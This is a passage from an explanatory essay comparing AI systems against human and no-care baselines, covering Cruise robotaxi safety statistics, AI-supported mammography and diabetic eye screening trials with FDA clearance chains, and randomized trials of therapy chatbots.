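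If the October crash had happened during that first million miles, it would hardly have changed the results. Twenty-four collisions instead of 23 would still be a 63% reduction. Cruise counted its car as the primary contributor only if it had contributed more to a collision's outcome than the other party, and it would presumably have assigned this collision to the Nissan. The 94% figure might therefore have left out the part of the harm that the robotaxi alone caused.

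### Harms a human would not have caused

The law professor Matthew Wansley says in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* that autonomous vehicles "will make errors that human drivers would not make". A crash rate counts crashes caused by these errors together with ordinary crashes, and it falls when the cars avoid errors that humans would make. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that people deciding whether to deploy a system can't treat the errors it introduces and the errors it avoids as interchangeable.

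They call a bad result that wouldn't have happened without the AI a "counterfactual miss", and a good result that wouldn't have happened without it a "counterfactual hit". Misses attract investigations, lawsuits and headlines. Hits mostly go unnoticed, since nobody reviews a decision that turned out well. The value of deployment to the person who decides on it is then:

value of deployment = value of the outcomes + Σ (probability of each hit or miss × chance that someone notices it × the credit or penalty that follows)

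Their main example is a clinician who reads scans for cancer with an AI's help. All the numbers are illustrative. Among 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The clinician alone misses 55 of the cancers and raises 180 false alarms, while the clinician with the AI misses 40 and raises 160. Lehner and Yeo give a detected cancer a value of 2, a missed one −10, a false alarm −1 and a correct all-clear 1. The totals are:

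Without AI: (145 × 2) − (55 × 10) − 180 + 620 = 180

With AI: (160 × 2) − (40 × 10) − 160 + 640 = 400

On outcomes alone, the AI more than doubles the value. But the drop from 55 missed cancers to 40 is a net figure. The AI leads the clinician to 25 cancers she would have missed, and also makes her miss 10 that she would have found. The second part of the formula covers the cases that the AI changes:

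| Effect of using the AI | Patients | Cases someone notices | Credit or penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer | 25 | 0.25 | +5 | +1.25 |
| Causes a missed cancer | 10 | 8 | −30 | −240 |
| Causes a false alarm | 70 | 7 | −2 | −14 |
| Prevents a false alarm | 90 | 0.9 | +5 | +4.5 |

These add up to about −248, which reduces the 400 to 152. Almost all of that reduction comes from eight discovered mistakes. Since 152 is less than 180, a hospital that cares about its own position should refuse the tool, even though it is clearly better for patients.

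The conclusion depends on the invented numbers. If the penalty for a missed cancer were 26 instead of 30, the hospital would have a small net gain. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, a tool that makes different mistakes from the clinician's can help patients more, because each can catch what the other misses, but it also produces more of the misses that lead to lawsuits. One remedy they tested, letting the software diagnose cancer by itself but never rule it out, removed nearly all the penalties but also about 15% of the benefit to patients.

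Lehner and Yeo open with Cruise as their example, and it partly fits. News of the woman a Cruise car dragged spread widely, but nobody could identify the people Cruise cars had avoided hitting. However, they write that this one event led California to pull Cruise's license, and they leave out the company's failure to disclose the dragging, which was half of the DMV's case. Because Cruise also misled its regulator, the example can't show how the public would treat an honest company after a similar crash. Their model also takes the penalties as given, so it can't be used to judge whether people are right to impose them.

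### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They showed different groups different levels of traffic risk, from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, and asked whether that risk was acceptable. By comparing the risk levels that were accepted at the same rate, they found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents wanted a much lower risk, about one hundredth of today's.

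Being four to five times as safe means causing 75% to 80% less harm. If injury crashes are a fair measure of harm, Waymo's reported record already meets that standard, but it falls far short of a 99% reduction.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan investigated the reasons for such demands in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), using three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. They identified two biases. People trust an algorithm less than a person, and most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. People were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars that fell short of extremely high standards, and the biases were hard to change.

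More recent experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reported in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), examined blame rather than how safe people require self-driving cars to be. Participants read about accidents in which the self-driving car was not at fault. They still held its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position, apparently because an autonomous car attracts attention and people more readily imagine what it might have done to avoid the accident.

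### Bias or reason?

That last result looks like a bias, and it would have been unfair to Cruise for the first half of the crash. If a human driver would also have hit the woman, the car's maker shouldn't owe more for the collision than a human would. But imagining what a different driver would have done is the right test for the second half.

People who think they drive better than average aren't always wrong. Suppose nine drivers in ten crash once per million miles and the tenth crashes 11 times (again, invented figures). The average is two crashes, so 90% of drivers crash half as often as the average. A robotaxi that crashes 1.2 times per million miles is 40% safer than the average, but nine people in ten would raise their own risk by switching to it. People do overrate their driving, so some of the demand for cars much safer than average is still mistaken. But a sober, attentive person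 who makes that demand may understand that the most dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate.

Deaths that would not have happened with human drivers are harder to assess. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city and robotaxis would kill 40, including 10 who would have survived among human drivers. Those ten deaths are a loss that the total doesn't show. But if nobody knows in advance who the ten will be, and everyone's risk falls by 60%, each of them had good reason to prefer the robotaxis beforehand. Airbags have killed some people who would otherwise have survived, including small children, and the response was to redesign airbags and move children to the back seat, not to abandon airbags. The objection is much stronger when the risk rises for an identifiable group, such as cyclists or people already lying in the road. The average can then stay the same or improve while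 some people's prospects get worse, as in the SUPPORT trial.

Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with robotaxis, and Starr's old finding that people accept far more risk from activities they choose suggests that this lack of consent matters to them. It is a reason to protect people outside the car better than its passengers, who chose the ride. It is not obviously a reason to prefer human drivers, because pedestrians never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers either. But most people who face danger from human drivers also drive, or ride with someone who does, so they get something back for the risk. A pedestrian who never uses a robotaxi bears a risk for the benefit of a company and its customers, at least until the streets become safer overall.

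A shared fault is a better reason for strictness. Every Cruise car with that software could have made the same mistake about a person underneath it, whereas the next human driver probably wouldn't repeat one driver's strange decision. A million safe miles is little evidence about a situation that hardly ever arises, and a shared fault can hurt several people before anyone understands it. But Cruise developed an update that it said would have kept the car still, and it could install that in the whole fleet, which nobody can do for human drivers. These are better reasons for quick reporting and the power to stop a fleet at once than for any particular crash rate.

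The human driver in the San Francisco crash fled, while Cruise paid the victim and lost its permits. A company can be easier to find than a person and better able to pay, which partly addresses the usual worry that a driverless car leaves no driver to hold responsible for harm. But a company also controls the evidence, which a hit-and-run driver mostly doesn't, so holding it responsible depends on rules that force it to hand that evidence over.

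These reasons justify requiring self-driving cars to do more than beat the average human driver, but they don't justify requiring them to be five times as safe, let alone a hundred. A stricter standard can also lead to more deaths by delaying the cars' introduction. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing self-driving cars onto US roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives over the long run in every scenario Kalra and Groves modeled, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

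Cruise cited this work in its report on its first million miles, saying that cars 10% safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 US deaths over 35 years. Most of that reduction has to come from the cars improving after their release. At the 2022 level of nearly 46,000 deaths a year, about 1.6 million people would die on American roads in 35 years. Self-driving cars that stayed 10% safer would prevent about 160,000 of those deaths, even if they replaced every human driver on the first day.

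The case for early release therefore depends heavily on whether cars improve faster on public roads than in testing, and on whether the public lets them stay there long enough to improve. Cruise's cars had driven their first million miles, compared favorably with human drivers, and had a fault that software could fix, but they were off California's roads 22 days after the crash.

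## AI screening for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease

Robotaxi researchers have to estimate their baseline from police records and mileage data. Medical researchers can often measure theirs directly by randomly assigning patients to an AI system or to ordinary care, but they still have to decide what counts as ordinary care. Two of the best-studied medical AI systems faced very different comparisons. One helps radiologists find breast cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and researchers compared it with a pair of specialists. The other checks people with diabetes for eye disease. It had to reach scores fixed in advance, regardless of how well a doctor would have done, and many of the people it could help would probably not have had an eye examination otherwise.

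### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national screening program. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second radiologist's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

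In MASAI's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of the examinations therefore had a single human reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial didn't test AI on its own.

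The group sizes in the table below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
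|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% less reading.

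### More cancers found, or fewer missed?

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, not the number found at screening. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A system that finds more of these will have a higher detection rate, but those women will only get treatment they didn't need. Interval cancers are better evidence of whether screening is missing the cancers that matter, because they are found within a couple of years anyway, often after causing symptoms.

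The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed, respectively. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have meant that both groups started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, most of the extra 76 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light does harm, and we don't yet know from the trial how many there were of each.

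About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that had grown beyond two centimeters or spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), and fewer outside the least aggressive subtype (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues reported these figures only descriptively, so they are at most a hint that the AI group's extra detections included dangerous cancers.

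### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a *non-inferiority trial*. Unlike an ordinary trial, which tests whether a new method is better than the old one, a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is at most slightly worse. That may be good enough if the new method has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods, and the new method passes only if the whole interval is within the non-inferiority margin they fixed in advance.

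MASAI's margin was 20%, so the AI group's true rate of interval cancers was allowed to be up to 1.20 times the other group's. The measured ratio was 0.88, a 12% reduction, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed narrowly because the top of that interval was just below 1.20, and it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

The trial also didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval wasn't entirely below 1. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, although the best estimate is a reduction.

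Setting the margin at 20% is a decision about how many missed cancers are acceptable. At the control group's rate, it allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or 350 per million. No statistical rule determines whether 44% less reading justifies allowing that many. A health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably demand a smaller margin than one about to cancel screenings because it has too few.

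### If the baseline were one radiologist

European guidelines recommend two readers per mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists for this. A single radiologist reads each mammogram in South Korea's national program, and usually in the United States as well. MASAI's result would probably have looked quite different against a single-reader baseline.

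*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* allows a rough estimate, using nearly 258,000 mammograms from a Danish program with two readers. The first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and the full process with both readers had 73.9%, almost exactly the same as MASAI's control group. If a lone Swedish radiologist did as well as a Danish first reader, the AI group's lead in sensitivity would grow from about 7 percentage points to about 17. This may exaggerate the gap, because a radiologist who knows a colleague will look at the same image may read it differently than one working alone.

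The result for workload would reverse in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram. A 44.2% reduction from two readings per mammogram leaves about 1.12 readings, which is 12% more than one. Copying MASAI there would improve detection but require more work from radiologists, so it could not be justified as a way to save their time.

But a weaker baseline doesn't guarantee a larger improvement. AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single readers, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%, about half of MASAI's 29%. The two studies differed in the software, the women and the way radiologists used the AI. The review that reports both results also calculates a combined figure but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

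The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a result that counted as non-inferior. If the second reader adds as much as it appears to in the Danish figures, AI alone would probably have found more cancers than one radiologist. So the same software could be slightly worse than current practice in a country where two radiologists read each mammogram, and better where only one does.

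### An eye test with a fixed pass mark

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and early treatment can often keep it from getting worse. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

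In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the manufacturer-funded trial behind this decision. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. To establish the correct answers, professional photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded them. The trial had no comparison group of doctors examining patients in the usual way.

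The test had to reach these scores for detecting disease that was more than mild:

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The results beat both targets, but the statistical test compared them with the lower figures in the second column. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true figure could have been slightly under the target. Another 40 people had no usable grade from the expert readers. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That result would have missed the target but still ruled out a figure below 75%.

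This is a limit on absolute performance, like the published failure rate that Levy and Perl want authorities to set. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the numbers reflected regulatory requirements and the trial's expected enrollment, so they weren't purely a judgment about safety.

A human-performance baseline would have been much easier to beat than the FDA's fixed score, and would have protected patients less. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. A program that missed half of all cases could have matched the doctors in two of those studies, but it would have failed the FDA's test badly. The comparison is only approximate because the studies had different patients.

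The FDA also made a non-deployment argument in public. Malvina Eydelman, the official responsible for eye devices, pointed out that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, as Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports. The 2018 trial couldn't measure how much those missed visits mattered, because everyone in it took the test.

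### When the alternative is no examination

A later trial, ACCESS, did measure it. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. None had had an eye examination in the previous six months. The researchers randomly assigned 81 of them to IDx-DR, which took five to ten minutes during the clinic visit. The other 83 got a referral to an eye doctor, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered, and a handout on how to arrange one. (The FDA had authorized the test only for people aged 22 and over.)

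Everyone in the AI group completed the examination. In the other group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months, whereas the researchers had expected about 60%. They excluded one participant who had joined another eye study.

The gap is real, but 100% against 22% probably overstates the benefit. Patients in the AI group took the test on the day they enrolled, so a figure near 100% was almost guaranteed. The six-month limit also put the referral group at a disadvantage. About three quarters of that group had had an eye examination at some point, and a patient whose last one was seven months earlier might have had the next one on time and still counted as a failure.

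The test flagged 25 of the 81 patients in the AI group, and 16 of those 25 then saw an eye doctor. That is 64% of the flagged patients and 20% of the whole group. In the referral group, 18 people (22%) saw an eye doctor, which is roughly the same number. Wolf and colleagues conclude that AI improves follow-up, but they compare the 64% of flagged patients with the 22% of the entire referral group. The difference between the groups is that the 16 patients had all tested positive, whereas none of the 18 had the disease.

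However, the test's specificity of 78.9%, measured against a retina specialist's review of the images, implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients were false positives. If the roughly 10 real cases followed up at the same rate as the other flagged patients, about 6 saw an eye doctor.

Wolf and colleagues also chose their baseline deliberately. They considered comparing AI with remote screening, in which staff photograph the eyes and a human expert grades the pictures elsewhere, but decided against it, partly because researchers hadn't validated those services against patients' outcomes. Remote screening would have been a harder baseline to beat, since it also spares patients the extra visit. In RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda that *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes, everyone had a photograph taken, and researchers randomly assigned the 275 people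 who needed a referral to an immediate AI result or a later one from human graders. With AI, 51.5% went to their appointment, against 39.6% without it, a gap of 12 percentage points compared with 42 in ACCESS.

### How much accuracy is uptake worth?

A less accurate test can find more disease if far more people take it. The number of cases that reach an eye doctor is:

cases reaching a doctor = people with the disease × share tested × sensitivity × share who follow up

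Suppose 1,000 young people have diabetes and 100 of them have eye disease, which is close to the rate in ACCESS. Assume, generously, that an eye doctor never misses a case and that patients already at the doctor's need no further follow-up. The AI test's sensitivity of 85.7% comes from an earlier study of young people by the same group. The other figures in the table come from ACCESS unless noted.

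| Route | Share tested | Sensitivity | Cases found | Cases reaching an eye doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral, with the uptake in ACCESS | 22% | 100% | 22 | 22 |
| Referral, with the uptake researchers expected | 60% | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| AI test, 64% follow up | 100% | 86% | 86 | 55 |
| AI test, 30% follow up | 100% | 86% | 86 | 26 |
| Invented test that misses half of cases, 64% follow up | 100% | 50% | 50 | 32 |

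At the uptake rates in ACCESS, AI screening gets two and a half times as many cases to a doctor as referral does. Even the inaccurate test in the last row gets more cases to a doctor than referral would if the examining doctor never missed one, and AI needs a sensitivity of only about 34% to match referral. This is the strongest argument for a non-deployment baseline in medicine, and similar reasoning applies to people who can't get a therapist.

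The argument could also justify a very poor product, and it depends on two numbers that have nothing to do with the software. If 60% of patients had gone to the eye doctor, as the researchers expected, referral would have done better than AI screening. The two routes do equally well when about 55% go. Wolf and colleagues cite estimates that between 35% and 72% of young people with diabetes get the recommended examinations, so AI screening would do better than referral in some places and worse in others.

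Follow-up matters just as much. In ACCESS, where the follow-up rate was 64%, a coordinator explained the result and the next step to each patient. According to Wolf and colleagues, only 5% to 30% of patients with a positive result see a specialist after ordinary remote screening. At 30%, the AI test is barely better than referral, and at 5% it gets only 4 cases to a doctor.

The test's false alarms would send fewer healthy people to the eye doctor than referral would. With the earlier study's specificity of 79.3%, the test would flag about 186 of the 900 healthy people, and about 119 of those would make an unnecessary visit. With referral, at 22% uptake, 198 of the 900 would go.

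Of the 22 people with the disease who would have gone to an eye doctor, the AI test misses about 3. If they skip the appointment because the test cleared them, they end up worse off, even though patients as a whole are better off. They also miss a check for other conditions, such as glaucoma, which IDx-DR doesn't look for. A clinic can reduce this harm by offering the AI test mainly to people who haven't kept up with their eye appointments and telling everyone else to keep seeing their eye doctor. That would make the non-deployment baseline accurate for the people who take the test.

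### Clearance by equivalence

IDx-DR had to meet fixed scores because it was the first of its kind. Later products usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company has to persuade the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The baseline is then an earlier device rather than a doctor or a fixed score. Most medical AI reaches American patients this way. Of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026, 84 went through 510(k), according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

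When the FDA authorized IDx-DR, it created a new category for this kind of software, with rules for every later product in it. The 2018 decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes as *IDx-DR*, lists these rules. Companies must measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions and report confidence intervals, but the rules don't set a minimum for either measure.

One chain of clearances runs from that decision to July 2026:

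| Device | Predicate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | None | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Updated IDx-DR, 2021 | IDx-DR, 2018 | No new clinical data | No new clinical data |
| iPredict-DR, 2026 | Updated IDx-DR, 2021 | 85.6% | 91.8% |

The 2018 figures are raw counts, before the small statistical correction in the trial's headline results. The 2021 version had new on-screen instructions and other changes to the software around the diagnosis. Innolitics' copy of the 2021 *IDx-DR* summary shows that the manufacturer supported this version with software checks and a usability study. FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR, from another company, after a new trial with 871 people in its main analysis.

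The sensitivity reported for iPredict-DR is almost two points lower than for IDx-DR, or about two more missed cases in every hundred, but the comparison is unfair to iPredict-DR. When the expert readers couldn't grade a patient's images, the iPredict-DR trial counted the patient as having the disease, so if the software cleared that patient, it was marked as a missed case. The IDx-DR trial left such patients out of its main result. The difference could also easily be chance, because with 215 positive cases, the 95% interval for iPredict-DR runs from 80.3% to 89.7%.

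Because of the same uncertainty, trials of this size couldn't reliably detect a real decline of two or three points. This allows risk creep along the chain, a problem that developers of frontier models also face when they compare each model with the last. Non-inferiority margins allow it too. If four successive mammography systems each had an interval cancer rate 20% higher than the one before, the rate would more than double.

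AEYE-DS is a clearer example of a loosened standard. The FDA cleared it in 2022, with the original IDx-DR as its predicate. The summary, available from Innolitics, lists stricter goals than IDx-DR had faced: the lower ends of the confidence intervals had to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. With one picture of each eye, AEYE-DS met both goals, with a measured sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 91.4%. With two pictures of each eye, it missed the specificity goal, with a lower end of 85.2%. The FDA cleared it for use with either one or two pictures. According to the summary, the extra false alarms did "not involve any risks", but this leaves out the cost of an unnecessary specialist visit.

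FDA (2024) then cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera, this time with the company's own 2022 version as the predicate. Two new studies found sensitivities of 92% and 93%, almost the same as before. But the studies were smaller and provided weaker evidence. The lower ends of their intervals were 79% and 80%, and neither would have met the 2022 goal of 82%.

The chain doesn't seem to have produced worse eye tests so far. One reason is that companies with new products have kept testing them against expert grading of high-quality images, using the same disease scale as the 2018 trial, so every product in the chain is compared with a common standard outside it. This safeguard is weaker when a company doesn't test on new patients. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that for another IDx-DR update in 2022, the manufacturer ran the new software on the images from the original trial and got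 87.7% and 90.1%. This confirms that the update did not worsen performance on those images, but it can't reveal a problem with today's patients or clinics.

The FDA could prevent most creep by publishing a minimum score for the whole category, or by requiring comparison with the best device on the market instead of any legally marketed predecessor. France's rules for guided transport similarly require engineers to account for improvements since the reference system opened.

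### Performance after deployment

Evidence from ordinary use is fairly good for mammography. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national program introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had a third less reading to do. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and called women back at about the same rate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany also normally uses two independent readers, so the baseline is comparable to MASAI's.

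Neither study assigned women to AI at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the improvement. These figures count cancers found at screening and do not measure how many of the extra ones would ever have caused harm.

The software also keeps changing. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Researchers in Norway used past mammograms to compare versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the AI model they were studying. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, the outcome that MASAI's researchers had considered most important.

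Much less seems to be known about how accurate the eye tests are in everyday use. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the test. The company accepts legal liability for the test's diagnoses. For AEYE-DS, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written largely by the company's own staff, reports on the three studies done for FDA clearance.

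There are reasons to expect somewhat worse results outside trials. In the 2018 trial, almost a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils before the software could give a result. Wolf and colleagues mention studies of adults in ordinary clinics where staff didn't use drops and more of the images were unusable. Patients whose images are unusable still need an appointment with an eye doctor, and many of them won't make one.

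Missed cases are harder to count in eye screening than in breast screening. Swedish researchers could find interval cancers because women with breast cancer eventually get a diagnosis, even if screening missed it. When an eye test wrongly clears someone, nobody may notice until that person's next examination or until their sight gets worse. Clinics could estimate how many cases the software misses by having experts read a random sample of the images it cleared. In ACCESS, a retina specialist checked every image because the FDA hadn't authorized the test for patients as young as those in the trial.

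## Therapy chatbots compared with a therapist or with no care

For people with depression or anxiety, the alternative to an AI system is often no care, as it was for many of the diabetes patients who missed their eye examinations. Nearly 58 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for each available provider.

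The choice of baseline matters because a chatbot that would compare badly with a good therapist may compare very well with no care. Companies that make therapy chatbots naturally prefer to compare them with no care, and the best-known trial of one made the same comparison.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth built Therabot to provide cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

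The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The first group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. The second group got access after eight weeks. By then, average symptom scores had fallen by these amounts:

| Condition | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (27-point scale) | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
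| Generalized anxiety | 3.18 | 1.11 | 2.07 |
| Eating disorder risk (100-point scale of weight concerns) | 10.23 | 3.70 | 6.53 |

Dartmouth announced that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people who used its chatbot, Therabot. But people on the waiting list, who didn't use it, improved more than half as much. If both groups started out equally depressed, Therabot accounts for about 24 of the 51 percentage points, which is still a substantial effect.

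Participants also rated their trust in and communication with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rated theirs with a therapist. No therapist treated anyone in the trial, so it did not directly compare Therabot with a human-performance baseline.

According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot project, said that staff had monitored every message in near real time. When software detected signs of a crisis, it showed the user ways to get help, and staff assessed the risk themselves when necessary. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At that rate, a million users would need about 264,000 interventions. The 28 interventions probably contributed little to the symptom improvements, but they may have contributed a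 lot to the safety record.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if Therabot had seriously harmed none of its 106 users, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as about 3%, by the same calculation used to put an upper limit on self-driving cars' death rate from miles driven without a death.

### What a waiting list measures

People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better two months later anyway. Comparing the chatbot group with people on a waiting list corrects for this, but it can't show why the chatbot group did better. The therapy may have worked, or people may have benefited from daily attention and the hope that something would help. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the scores came from their own answers, so their expectations may have affected the results.

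If people would otherwise have had no help, relief that comes from attention and hope still counts as a benefit over a non-deployment baseline. The bigger problem is that being on a trial's waiting list isn't the same as having no chatbot. Someone who expects treatment in eight weeks may put off looking for help elsewhere, which would make the waiting-list group do worse than people who had never heard of the trial.

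In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by studying people who were already waiting for eating disorder treatment, so a comparison with waiting matched their actual situation. The chatbot followed fixed rules instead of generating its own replies, and it provided only a single session.

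Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list also can't show whether something cheaper or safer would have helped as much. At the FDA meeting, the psychiatrist John Torous worried that many studies of digital mental health tools had used waiting lists or other inactive comparisons. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such tools, agreed that the concern was valid and added that the tools helped most when people weren't getting any other care.

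### Harder comparisons

The first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot used a slightly harder baseline. College students talked to Woebot, an earlier rule-based chatbot, for two weeks, while a comparison group received only information. Woebot reduced depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more, but the difference in anxiety wasn't significant. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, which reviews 14 studies, similarly found short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety.

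Newer trials have compared chatbots with each other. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-week trial in which 160 people used either a version of Woebot with generative AI or the older rule-based version. The comparison isolates what generative AI adds, but both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either version is better than using no chatbot.

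Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT, or a group that only filled in assessments. ChatGPT may be the most realistic baseline for a new therapy app, because people who can't get the app can still use ChatGPT. But with about 62 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily miss a smaller but real difference between two chatbots.

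A therapist is the hardest baseline for a therapy chatbot to meet. In a 2025 trial, Liana Spytska studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones in Ukraine. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35%, depending on the scale, among those who used a chatbot called Friend, and by 45% to 50% among those who saw a therapist. The therapy consisted of three one-hour sessions a week, far more than most patients get. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of either improvement would have happened anyway. If Friend helped at all, it was better than no care but worse than a therapist, so whether it met the baseline depends on which of those the women would otherwise have had.

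### Therabot is not ChatGPT

It would be a mistake to apply Therabot's results to the general-purpose chatbots that many people use for emotional support. Jacobson's team first trained models on online support forums and on psychotherapy transcripts, but the resulting chatbots were unsafe or ineffective, so experts wrote new training conversations by hand. Since real therapy transcripts weren't good enough, it seems optimistic to assume that general training on the internet would be.

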